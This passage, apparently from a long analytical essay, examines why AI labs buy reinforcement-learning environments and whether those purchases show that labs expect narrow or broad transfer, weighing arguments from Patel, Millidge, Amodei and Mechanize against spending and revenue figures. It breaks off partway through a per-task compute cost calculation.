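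Prime Intellect said in its launch announcement that it had chosen the bounties with a view to building INTELLECT-3, its own open model for coding and agentic tasks. Other people can train on the entries too. *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, explains the hub to newcomers and goes on to train a language model with GRPO.

### OpenEnv and NeMo Gym

Meta's PyTorch team, which works on a widely used AI software library, and the model-sharing company Hugging Face run a similar project called OpenEnv. It is mainly a shared standard for how a model and an environment exchange actions and results. Developers package environments in a common format and put them on Hugging Face's site, where the ready-made ones include games, coding and web browsing. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* says that the same environment should work for both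 training and deployment, when an agent does real work for a user. A typical entry on Prime Intellect's Hub, by contrast, is a set of tasks with a score attached.

Nvidia has its own open library for building environments, NeMo Gym. These projects overlap more than they compete. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the committee that governs OpenEnv includes Nvidia, Prime Intellect and Microsoft, as well as Mercor and Fleet, which sell environments. A common format suits them all. If every lab's training software can run it, vendors don't have to rebuild their products for each customer, and labs can change vendors more easily.

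### Reading demand from a public hub

A hub is useful as evidence because anyone can inspect it. A researcher could sort the entries by subject, identify which ones are versions of benchmarks, read the graders, and use Prime Intellect's usage figures to see which environments people install. Outside researchers can't do this with environments supplied under a contract between Anthropic and Fleet.

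But most hub users are not the people whose expectations are in question. User counts might also treat a student who installs a mathematics environment the same as a company that runs it a million times, and an installation doesn't show whether someone trained a model on the environment or only tested one with it. The environments on hubs are just as unrepresentative, since volunteers write what interests them or what Prime Intellect offers to pay for, and most can't afford to build an accurate copy of Slack.

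The most valuable environments that frontier labs order are the least likely to appear on a hub, because labs pay extra for exclusive rights so that nobody else can train on the same tasks. If a hub has few environments for insurance claims, for example, labs may not want them, or they may want them enough to have paid to keep them private.

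## The view that the purchases show labs expect narrow transfer

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that labs would not be buying so many environments if they expected their models to generalize well. He was puzzled by people who expected human-level AI within a few years and were also enthusiastic about scaling up RL. If models were about to learn the way people do, he wrote, the approach of training them on checkable outcomes would be "doomed".

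### Patel's argument

Patel pointed to the "entire supply chain" of companies that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He calls this "pre-baking" skills. People manage without it, since nobody has to rehearse every program they might one day use. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Labs pay many companies to help teach their models particular skills, such as browsing and spreadsheet work, before release.
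2. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they won't.
3. If they will, teaching them these skills in advance is pointless.
4. If they won't, human-level AI is not near, because people do learn on the job.
5. Labs don't spend heavily on things they consider pointless.
6. So labs expect that models won't soon learn on the job.
7. If the labs are right, human-level AI is not near.

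Patel doesn't state step 5, but he needs it to infer the labs' beliefs from their spending. He uses "human-level AI" to mean something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expected such a system within "the next decade or two", so "not near" means only that it won't arrive in the next few years.

Patel's best example is PowerPoint. Some people who expect rapid progress say that labs only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers can then solve everything else. A model doesn't need a consultant's skill with slides to do that research, so Patel took the labs' interest in such skills as a hint that they expect models to "continue to fare poorly at generalizing and on-the-job learning".

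Generalizing from earlier training is a different ability from learning on the job, as a model would if it made bad slides, took in a manager's corrections and made good ones within a week. A lab whose models were good enough at either would have less need for a PowerPoint environment. If Patel's argument works, then, the purchases are evidence that the labs' models are not good enough at either.

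Patel thinks robotics shows the same weakness most clearly. With very little practice, a person can do useful work with today's robots by remote control. He concludes that the hardware is already good enough and that the missing part is a learner as capable as the person. Without one, companies have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, applies a similar comparison to office work. The startup Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. But training in simulation works less well for many other tasks. Lee thinks gaps between simulation and reality help explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics far more than law or sales.

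Other people in robotics expect the current methods to be enough. Vedder predicts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots will follow the path of language models, with imitation on a very large scale and then RL in simulation. If so, collecting examples from a thousand homes could be an early stage of a method that works. The comparison shows that robots now learn much less efficiently than people, which few dispute, but it doesn't show how long that will last.

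### What Patel takes from Millidge

Patel supports his argument with a passage from *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a blog post by Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra. The post is mainly about why models have improved. Forecasters often attribute to "algorithmic progress" any improvement that more computing power can't explain. Millidge thinks most of that improvement comes from better data, meaning data that more closely resembles the tasks people want models to do (or, as he says "cynically", the tests).

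He compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. By his account, their architectures are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs much better because it trained on more data, especially data aimed at the abilities people measure. He likens Llama 2 to a child from the jungle sitting an exam, and Qwen3 to an equally able child whose parents have prepared it for that exam since birth. The prepared child does much better, even on questions it has never seen.

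Millidge regards environments as the latest version of this preparation. Labs pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and worked answers, and they now also pay for pixel-perfect copies of sites like Airbnb. He compares this to the expert systems of earlier AI research, in which experts programmed their reasoning as rules. He thinks the effort involved suggests that models "still lack the critical core of learning" that a human-level system must have. He also thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive.

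But Millidge said this moved him only "slightly" towards expecting human-level AI later. He warned that he had no detailed evidence and that the post was "theoretically just vibes". As a test, he proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same amount of computing, to see which change mattered more.

Patel later ran a similar test with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) covers pretraining, a model's first training on large amounts of text. It compares architectures from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and datasets from a 9-billion-token collection of web pages linked on Reddit to much larger and more carefully filtered ones. Patel reports that data explained more of the improvement than architecture did.

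That supports Millidge's main thesis, but not the part about experts. According to Patel, the datasets improved mainly because of better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without knowing much about medicine or law. The study also didn't test RL environments. Even if pretraining depends heavily on data, practice in one environment could still help a great deal in others.

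### What the spending could support

It is easy to run together three claims here:

- Current models transfer narrowly.
- The labs believe that this will last.
- Human-level AI is therefore distant.

The purchases are at best indirect evidence that current models transfer narrowly. Labs can test their models on held-out tasks and see results that outsiders can't, so their purchases may reflect those results. But suppose a model succeeds at 70% of PowerPoint tasks thanks to its training on other programs, and a PowerPoint environment would raise that to 90%. A lab might well pay for the improvement even though most of the skill had transferred. Buying the environment shows that transfer is incomplete, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is narrow.

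The purchases are little evidence of what labs expect beyond the next model or two. If environments go out of date as quickly as Halluminate's chief executive says, a lab that buys one today needs to believe only that the environment will improve a model it trains soon. The lab might have no view about how models will learn in 2030. A ten-year contract for spreadsheet tasks would be much better evidence that a lab expects transfer to stay narrow, but no such contract is publicly known.

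Spending alone can't show that human-level AI is distant. The labs would also have to be right that models will lack a certain ability, and human-level AI would have to depend on that ability.

### Would a good learner make the environments pointless?

Step 3 of Patel's argument is the weakest. Patel considers the objection that teaching a model a skill once, before release, is more efficient than having it learn the skill again for every user or company. He agrees that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools such as browsers and terminals.

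This is a large concession, because browsing is one of his two examples of pre-baking and Excel is about as common a tool as a browser. Suppose a model could learn a spreadsheet program on the job using $2 of computing per user. That would cost $2 million for a million users, while a detailed replica of a complex product with 300 tasks might cost $600,000 at reported prices. A lab might still buy the replica even if its model were excellent at learning on the job. Copies of the model could instead share what they learned, but the first users would still have to work with a model that didn't yet know the program.

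Patel replies that most jobs depend heavily on skills and context specific to one company. He describes a dinner where a biologist talked about looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this missed the point, because it isn't worth building a separate training pipeline for how each laboratory prepares its slides and for every other small task. Human workers are valuable, he argues, because they can learn such things without one.

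This seems to explain correctly why the jobs are hard to automate, but it weakens the inference from what labs buy to what they expect. As far as outsiders can tell, labs mostly buy copies of widely used products and tasks that recur across a profession. Even a model that learned well on the job would benefit most from knowing these on its first day. If labs were buying environments that taught the habits of particular biology laboratories, that would be much stronger evidence that they had given up on models learning on the job.

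A company can also train today's product by hand while it works on a better learner. Suppose the $600,000 package brings in an extra $200,000 a month. It pays for itself in three months, so buying it is a mistake only if the lab expects models to teach themselves the same skills sooner than that. A lab could be optimistic about the next three years, and even see a 50% chance of a breakthrough within one year, and still buy the package because it will need a competitive product if the breakthrough doesn't come.

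One commenter on Patel's essay made a similar point about reports that OpenAI had hired people from Wall Street to produce training data. The commenter thought OpenAI was more likely trying to sell specialized models to high-paying customers in the short term than using this as its general approach to human-level AI. The commenter said that data from a much more diverse part of the economy would count against this reading. Vendors' catalogues have since become very broad, but they don't show what any one lab bought.

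### Could the environments lead to a better learner?

The skills that labs teach now might also help produce the learner that Patel says is missing, for example by automating AI research. In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible", because a system without a child's basic ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

He cited the slides as evidence that labs weren't really pursuing this route. But labs have good reason to build their AI research tasks themselves, and if they do, outsiders will see the orders for consulting tasks and miss much of the research training. A lab could also use income from consultants to pay for research, so both kinds of training could serve the same plan.

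A second commenter asked whether training in enough different environments might teach a model how to learn, which would make the "pre-baking" a step towards learning on the job. The commenter suggested checking whether models trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster after release, without further training, which is a good test. If they do, and the effect grows with the number of environments, one would expect a lab that hoped for broad transfer to buy heavily. Experiments on transfer, unlike the size of a lab's budget, can help settle the question.

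Step 4 is also questionable, because AI could transform the economy without learning as people do. An online commenter described the labs as building a huge pipeline that finds valuable skills their models lack, makes environments to teach them, and adds those environments to the next big training run. The commenter conceded that this would be far less efficient than a human brain, but thought it might still automate most jobs within a decade or so.

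Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. Ten packages for each, at $600,000 per package, would cost $4.8 billion, which is less than a third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. So Millidge's worry about expense doesn't obviously hold for the software commonly used in each occupation. It is much stronger for the skills peculiar to each workplace, which nobody could list in advance. Patel thinks that because of these skills, no fixed set of skills is enough to automate even a single job, and this seems to be his real disagreement with the commenter. Labs' purchases of general-purpose environments don't help settle that disagreement.

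### How Patel and Millidge changed their views

By June 2026 Patel was describing the labs' purchases differently. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) presents them as a bet that training on millions of tasks in thousands of diverse environments will create general problem-solving skills. Optimists about this bet think a model that can hold six months of work in its context (the text it can take into account at once) could learn there, and may not need to update its weights on the job. In December Patel had taken the same kind of spending to show that labs expected poor generalization. If the spending fits both descriptions, it isn't evidence for one over the other.

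Patel himself now called it an open question whether the bet would succeed. He found some evidence of narrow transfer in computer use, where progress had been much slower than in coding even though a program can often check the result. He thought this was because a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's real checkout page, so labs need copies, which take a lot of work to build well. Skill at coding had evidently not carried over well enough to make up for the missing practice. But Patel also mentioned other possible causes, such as a shortage of good visual data in pretraining, so the slow progress may not be due to narrow transfer alone.

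He also took a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a hint that training on short tasks may not prepare models for long ones, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it. No lab can buy a realistic simulation of building a company or winning an election, so a model will have to get those skills by transfer or by learning from real work.

In his proposed solution, Patel now thought RL produces an agent competent enough to begin real work, even on unfamiliar projects, and that it could then learn from the experience. His December dilemma had left out this purpose for the environments. A model that can't use a browser won't get much useful experience from office work, so teaching it to browse is worthwhile even for a lab that expects models to learn on the job soon.

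Patel's critics still associated him with the view that transfer is narrow. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary from August 2026, summarizes his position as saying that AI learns a skill only where it has many well-specified, checkable examples of it, which it can then combine into somewhat new things. The commentary rejects this even as a description of current models.

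In September, Patel (2026) asked Millidge, John Schulman and Charlie O'Neill what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence hadn't transformed the world by 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Schulman co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, and O'Neill leads model training at Baseten.

Millidge's answer was close to the worry in his 2025 post. AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a persistent gap between simulation and reality could keep it from being useful elsewhere. This time he called that outcome unlikely, because "we do actually see this kind of generalization even from RL in practice already". A year earlier he had taken the need for so many environments as a sign that the core of learning was missing. He still treats a failure to generalize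 as the default explanation if progress stalls.

Schulman agreed with Millidge's answer and put more weight on uneven ability. Each new model catches up with people in some areas, but weaknesses in others, such as judgment and checking its own work, hold it back. This gives labs a reason to keep buying training for particular weaknesses. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news summary of the conversation, reports that Schulman still thought AI might surpass top human experts at all cognitive work on a computer within three or four years.

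O'Neill was less sure that the present methods would be enough, and asked how far they are from the best learner that could run on a chip. His account of why RL works includes both narrow and broad gains. As 张 reports it, a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, and these jumps look like steady progress when averaged over dozens of tasks. A lab could produce such a curve by training one skill after another, with little transfer between them. But O'Neill also credited "horizon generalization", which presumably means that skills from shorter tasks carry over to longer ones. That would be a form of transfer, and it conflicts with what Patel took Amodei's remark to suggest.

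The conversation also suggests that learning on the job was still unsolved nine months after Patel's essay. O'Neill said that when a model learns through hundreds of small updates for a particular company, common methods make it forget general abilities. RL causes less forgetting but adds little new knowledge. The three expected labs to go from retraining their models every few months to every week, every day and eventually every hour, at which point the problem would be effectively solved. Patel's dilemma leaves out this gradual route, in which labs would keep using environments and also incorporate what their models learn at work.

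None of the three is employed by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Patel chose them partly because people at more open companies can speak on the record. Their informed views are evidence about how well RL generalizes, but they don't show what the biggest buyers expect.

Patel changed his mind about timing soon afterwards. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He now thought AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months, and that its discoveries would then improve models at everything else, a route he had dismissed a year before.

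Patel (2026) is still not convinced that current models generalize well. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he describes them as worse than people at almost everything, and remarks that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but can't be his video editor. He argues that a model can become very good at AI research while remaining narrow, because the field offers many measures that a program can check. A lab that agreed with him could buy PowerPoint environments for this year's customers and still expect human-level AI within a few years.

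## The view that the purchases are meant to produce broad transfer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the opposite explanation for the purchases. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him why labs build so many environments if their models will soon learn on the job. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety in training for models to become good at things they never practised.

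### What Amodei said

Patel asked whether scaling up RL was supposed to teach particular skills or "meta-learning", the ability to learn. Amodei replied that his view hadn't changed since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued there that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic inputs, among them the amount of computing and the amount and variety of data. He added that Anthropic's models improve steadily with more RL on a wide variety of tasks. He didn't say whether any of those tasks were held out of training, so the improvement is not yet evidence of transfer.

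Patel then raised his objection about Excel and PowerPoint, which he associated with the RL researcher Rich Sutton. Amodei called it "a red herring" to treat RL as different from pretraining in this respect. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, trained on a narrow range of text and didn't generalize well, but GPT-2 began to generalize after training on a broad sample of the web. Amodei thinks RL is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and now to many other tasks.

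Patel pressed Amodei on why companies were teaching models to use Slack. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said it gathers a wide range of data "because we want to generalize" and doesn't try to teach every possible skill. He recalled giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it.

He conceded one part of the objection, that models need trillions of words of text and people don't. He called this a genuine puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter. A model starts from random weights, so its training may have to supply some of what evolution has already built into a person's brain.

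Amodei's answer is the most direct public evidence of what a large buyer wants from its environments, and it contradicts Patel's inference. But it describes an aim, and he mostly forecast results rather than reporting them, saying he expected to "increasingly get generalization". When Patel suggested that his emphasis on checkable tasks showed a lack of faith in transfer, Amodei did claim that some was already happening. "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't," he said. He gave no figures, and he allowed that this kind of transfer might not extend to tasks such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

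### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

GPT-1 was trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books, including adventure, fantasy and romance, according to Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Amodei misremembered this text as fan fiction. After the team trained the model further on examples from each test, it beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 datasets, including one of English exams for schoolchildren. So even training on text as narrow as novels taught the model something that carried over to exam questions, provided it also practiced on some of them.

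GPT-2 learned to do some tasks without that practice. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained it on about 8 million documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links that other users had rated well. With no further training, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on a reading-comprehension test where people score 89, and it matched or beat three of four systems that had been trained on the test's 127,000 examples. Its other results were much weaker. It correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions, and its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random.

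An equivalent change in RL would look something like this:

| | Text | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | Unpublished books | Competition mathematics, then code |
| Broad training | 8 million web pages | Environments from many kinds of work |
| Goal in training | Predict the next word | Get a high score from each task's grader |
| Sign of broad transfer | Answering questions without training on question-answering | Good work in a program or occupation for which the lab has no environment |

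The GPT-2 result is a less clear case of generalization than Amodei's account suggests. GPT-2 could translate French into English, badly, although the team had tried to remove all pages in other languages. The team found that about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000, had slipped through. Some of it was in English pages that quoted a French sentence and then translated it, so GPT-2 had seen demonstrations of translation that nobody had planned to include. A believer in narrow transfer could say that the web simply covered more tasks than the novels did. But 10 megabytes is around 500 times less French than researchers normally used for such work, so the model's skill in English must have helped a lot.

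GPT-2 was also a much bigger model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as having more than ten times GPT-1's parameters (adjustable weights) and training data. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four models of different sizes on the same web pages, which helps to separate the effect of size from the effect of data. The smallest, which was the size of GPT-1, got no more than 1% of the factual questions right, while GPT-2 got over five times as many, so varied data evidently wasn't enough by itself. If RL works the same way, a lab that trained a small model on thousands of purchased environments might see little transfer because of the model's size rather than a fault in the environments.

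### Mechanize's ten thousand years

Eight months before the interview, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made a similar argument in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, written for Mechanize, which makes coding environments. Like Patel, they think poorly of current training, and write that abilities learned in a few specialized environments "generalize poorly". But they expect training across thousands of diverse environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They compare this to GPT-3, which could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions.

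They estimate that this will take around 10,000 years of task time, measured by how long people would need to do the same tasks. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person working without a break would need about six years.
2. The RL stage of R1's training used about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations.
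3. A budget comparable to a frontier model's pretraining would be about 6 × 10^26 operations, or 1,000 times as many.
4. If task time grows in proportion, the lab needs about 6,000 years of it. The essay treats 10,000 as the right order of magnitude.

The third and fourth steps assume that the lab attempts each task and goes through the whole set as many times as DeepSeek did. If it made four times as many attempts at each task, it would need only a quarter of the tasks. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty.

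A bigger problem is that the calculation estimates how much task time would use up a certain computing budget, not how much would produce transfer. The essay later describes tens of thousands of years of experience as "required for robust, task-agnostic performance", but broad transfer could just as well appear after 500 years, or not at all. The only link to generalization is that GPT-3's training text would also have taken people tens of thousands of years to write, and there is no obvious reason to treat a year of writing as equivalent to a year of tasks.

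The estimate does show why labs can't rely on hand-made tasks if they want to train at this scale. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours. If each task took a person an hour and cost $200, the low end of the range founders reported, the full set would cost about $17.5 billion.

Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training" as a cheaper source of tasks. The model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and must write one that behaves identically. Grading is fairly objective because the new program can be compared with the original, and there is plenty of software to copy. They would start with simple command-line tools, such as obscure encryption programs, and move on to websites, professional software and games. The larger projects could take a person months, so each would supply a lot of task time. A model would have to read instructions closely, notice its own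 mistakes and keep going when something didn't work, which would also be useful in other jobs.

Mechanize admits that good tests are hard to write and that programmers seldom have to copy a program exactly. It also doubts that the method would lead to full automation, since a model could be a sophisticated coder and still be bad at management or at planning outside software. This doubt is important for the question of transfer because a thousand replication tasks might involve a thousand different programs, but the work is always programming. The proposal would therefore supply the quantity of tasks that Mechanize's analogy calls for, but only part of the variety.

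### Variety has to be bought

Kevin Lu, whom Barber and Denain cite on the difficulty of scaling up environments, argues that RL lacks a source of data as varied as the internet. People had filled the web with recipes, arguments, manuals and translations for their own reasons, and OpenAI could collect it at little cost. All of this text could be used for training without separate graders, because a model's prediction of the next word can be checked against the actual word. There is no comparable stock of tasks with graders. GitHub is probably the closest, but it covers only software development.

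Lu's argument partly supports Amodei's account. A lab that wanted broad transfer would have to pay for variety, so we should expect it to spend heavily. But the argument also makes the comparison with GPT-2 less reassuring, because the variety that enabled transfer from text may be too expensive to reproduce in environments. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a research overview, notes that nobody can write thousands more tasks by hand for every domain, and asks whether programs can generate them instead.

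The GPT-2 team, which included Amodei, had considered building variety by hand and decided against it. At the time, the two most ambitious attempts to train a language model on many tasks had used 10 and 17 combinations of a dataset and a goal. The team suggested thinking of each combination as a single training example. Machine-learning systems tended to need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize, so researchers might need that many combinations, which the team thought would be very difficult to make. The team used web text to avoid having to make them by hand.

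Buying environments looks like a return to the approach they rejected, with far more money. One billion dollars could buy about 1,670 detailed product copies, which is within the range they had in mind. Their estimate was only a rough guess about much weaker systems, but by that standard Amodei's plan is at least possible.

A more serious difference is that somebody chooses the environments. The GPT-2 team knew that another group had got its best results by selecting web pages that resembled its target test, but they declined to do the same because they wanted to "avoid making assumptions about the tasks to be performed ahead of time". A lab that orders a copy of Salesforce has made that kind of assumption. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs concentrate heavily on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". An order could include a thousand products and still contain almost nothing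 about calming an angry customer or deciding which of two projects to drop, because such work is hard to simulate and harder to score. Adding another thousand products chosen in the same way would leave the same gaps.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said that these tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities. If buyers are turning away from mathematics for that reason, they care enough about transfer to give up tasks that are easy to create. A researcher at a smaller lab, however, wanted tasks to be "similar to each other" and to draw on common skills. Such tasks might help a model build one skill on another, but training on them is quite different from training on as wide a range as possible.

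Focusing on the number of environments may also be a mistake. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) favours fidelity over "sheer count" and aims its environments at abilities that agents lack. *Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026) reports gains beyond the training tasks from a single detailed simulation of customer support. If that holds generally, even a lab that expects broad transfer has less reason to buy thousands of environments.

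### Reasons to discount the speakers

Amodei has a commercial interest in this account. Investors will pay more for a company whose spending produces general ability than for one that has to buy each skill separately, and customers want a model that can handle work its maker never saw. He also has knowledge that outsiders lack, because he worked on GPT-2 and can see how Anthropic's models do on held-out tasks. His experience with GPT-2 could also mislead him, since he saw variety work once and may be quick to see it happening again.

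Mechanize has a different interest, since it benefits if labs believe they need thousands of RL environments, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply to work on them. But labs would also need thousands if transfer were narrow, and would have to keep buying more as new skills came up. Mechanize therefore has a clear motive to say that labs should buy many environments, and a weaker one to say that the purchases will produce general ability.

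### What the two views predict

If Amodei is right, a lab should need fewer new environments for each new skill as its collection grows. Suppose a lab has trained a model on 100 software products. On the next product, the model succeeds at 30% of tasks before any practice and needs 300 practice tasks to reach 90%. If transfer is broad, then after training on 1,000 products the model might start at 70% on an unfamiliar product and need only 50 practice tasks to reach 90%. If transfer is narrow, it should still start at about 30% and need about 300, unless the new product closely resembles one it trained on.

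Total spending wouldn't reveal the difference. A lab that needed only 50 tasks per product might train on six times as many products for the same total cost. Labs also move on to harder work as their models improve, so the number of tasks per skill could rise even while transfer was getting better. A fair comparison would have to use new products of about the same difficulty each time.

If Amodei is right, models should also improve at occupations for which nobody bought an environment. Suppose a lab buys environments for 100 of the 800 or so occupations that Mercor's chief executive counts in the United States. It could test the model on work from the other 700 just before and after RL. Pretraining would be the same in both tests, so it couldn't explain an improvement. If the narrow view is right, the gains should be mostly in jobs that closely resemble the first 100, such as bookkeeping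 if the lab had bought accounting tasks. An outsider can't run this test properly, because a gain in, say, veterinary work might come from environments the lab bought without disclosing it.

A lab that found no such gains could still say that it hadn't yet trained on enough variety, as was true of GPT-1. Amodei's version is hard to refute because he didn't say how much variety would be enough. Mechanize's essay is easier to refute. Its main prediction would be wrong if a lab trained a large model on 10,000 years of tasks in thousands of varied environments and the model still did no better in the other 700 occupations.

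## The view that environments are cheap enough to buy whatever one expects

A lab can have good reason to buy environments even if it is unsure how broadly training transfers. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that transfer is narrow, in which case its next model will be poor at sales software unless it trains on it. A copy of the software with 300 tasks costs $600,000, and a model that was poor at it would cost the lab $20 million in lost business. Without the purchase, the lab's expected loss is 20% of $20 million, or $4 million. This is more than the price of the copy, so the lab should buy it even though it thinks transfer is probably broad.

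On this view, labs buy environments as insurance against narrow transfer, though practice on sales software may well improve the model even if transfer is broad. If labs buy for this reason, their orders show only that they aren't sure transfer will be broad. We couldn't infer from heavy buying that they expect little transfer, as Patel did in 2025, or that they expect a lot.

Barber and Denain write that computing costs will "dwarf" spending on environments, which is one premise of the argument. But a useless $1 million purchase wastes $1 million however much the buyer spends on computing, so the argument also depends on the lab losing something substantial if it doesn't buy.

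### What a lab stands to lose

Customers do seem to leave when a competitor's model gets better. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private-company research firm, businesses often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best at a task. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it could lose substantial revenue if one or two of them shifted work to a competitor.

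Something like this may have happened in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% that quarter, to $17 billion, after growing 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors' models in practice, though he also mentions claims that usage dips at that time of year.

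When a lab loses revenue, most of its costs remain. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, explain that Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and compare it to an airline that must pay for leased planes whether or not the seats are full. A $1 billion environment budget is about 1.5% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If no costs fell when customers left, the budget would pay for itself by preventing a revenue loss of that size. That assumption slightly favors the argument, because Anthropic also bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts that quarter and could presumably buy less if demand dropped.

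A lab could lose much more than a few customers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds at "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve their own successors. A lab that believed this would pay almost anything to avoid a weakness in AI research, but it would have much less reason to pay to avoid a weakness in making slides.

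This argument wrongly equates lacking a particular environment with falling behind in general. Nobody outside the labs knows how many customers Anthropic would lose if it had never trained on a copy of Salesforce. The $20 million in the opening example is invented. If the true figure were $2 million, the expected loss would be $400,000, and the lab should not spend the $600,000.

### Environments beside the computing budgets

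Environments look very cheap next to OpenAI's budget. Barber and Denain cite a projection that the company would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double its 2025 figure. At that rate, it would spend $10 million, the estimated price of 500 website copies for ChatGPT Agent, in less than five hours.

The projected $19 billion for research computing is separate from the $19 billion in OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which covers all research and development. The projection may be out of date. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing for the year. That total should include computing used to answer customers' requests, so $19 billion of it could still be for research.

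The $1 billion budget, however, was Anthropic's, and Anthropic's computing expense is harder to interpret. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Half a year of the $1 billion budget would be 5.6% of the 2026 figure.

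But the $8.945 billion appears to cover serving customers as well as research. Sacra warns that the figure can't be used to work out the cost of serving customers, because it includes other spending. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes the prospectus on needing computing to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" models, which also suggests that the figure covers both. Since environments are used only for training, it is fairer to compare spending on them with the research part alone.

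The best available split of Anthropic's computing spending is for 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research that year and $2.7 billion on inference, which means running finished models for customers. Research was therefore about 60% of the total. That share is a poor guide to 2026, because revenue has grown much faster than spending on computing. Inference cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed $9.8 billion for inference in the first half of 2026, which is more than it spent on all computing. Inference must therefore have become cheaper per dollar of revenue, but the size of the drop isn't public. If the cost had halved to 30 cents, about $4.1 billion would be left for research, and half a year of the $1 billion budget would be 12% of that.

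| Computing | Amount | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research only, projected for 2026 | $19 billion | 5% |
| Anthropic, research only, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 24% |
| Anthropic, all computing, first nine months of 2026 at an annual rate | $25.1 billion | 4% |

In 2025, Anthropic's leaders discussed spending $1 billion on environments, almost a quarter of what the company spent on research computing that year. They presumably expected computing to grow, but this was still a large sum, and it is hard to believe that nobody asked what it would achieve. A year later, the same budget would have been about 4% of spending on all computing. The insurance argument therefore fits Anthropic in late 2026 better than it fits Anthropic when it was planning the purchases.

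RL is only part of research computing, which also includes pretraining and experiments. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a post on an AI safety research forum, ryan_greenblatt (2025) thought it would be "non-crazy" for AI companies to spend a twentieth of their money on environments. That would be $1.5 billion for OpenAI, which he expected to spend around $30 billion in 2025, and $300 million for Anthropic, which he expected to spend about $6 billion. He also guessed that labs would spend about ten times as much on RL computing as on environments.

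### The computing that one task uses

Comparing budgets doesn't show whether an individual task is cheap to use. In August 2025 Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that a lab would soon use about $2,400 of computing on each task. They are the founders of Mechanize, which sells expensive ones. Their calculation has four steps:

1. A rollout produces about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The figure was about 100,000 at the time, and Epoch AI had found that it was growing fivefold a year.
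2. A million tokens cost $15, the price that xAI charged customers for the output of its model Grok 4. One rollout then costs $7.50.
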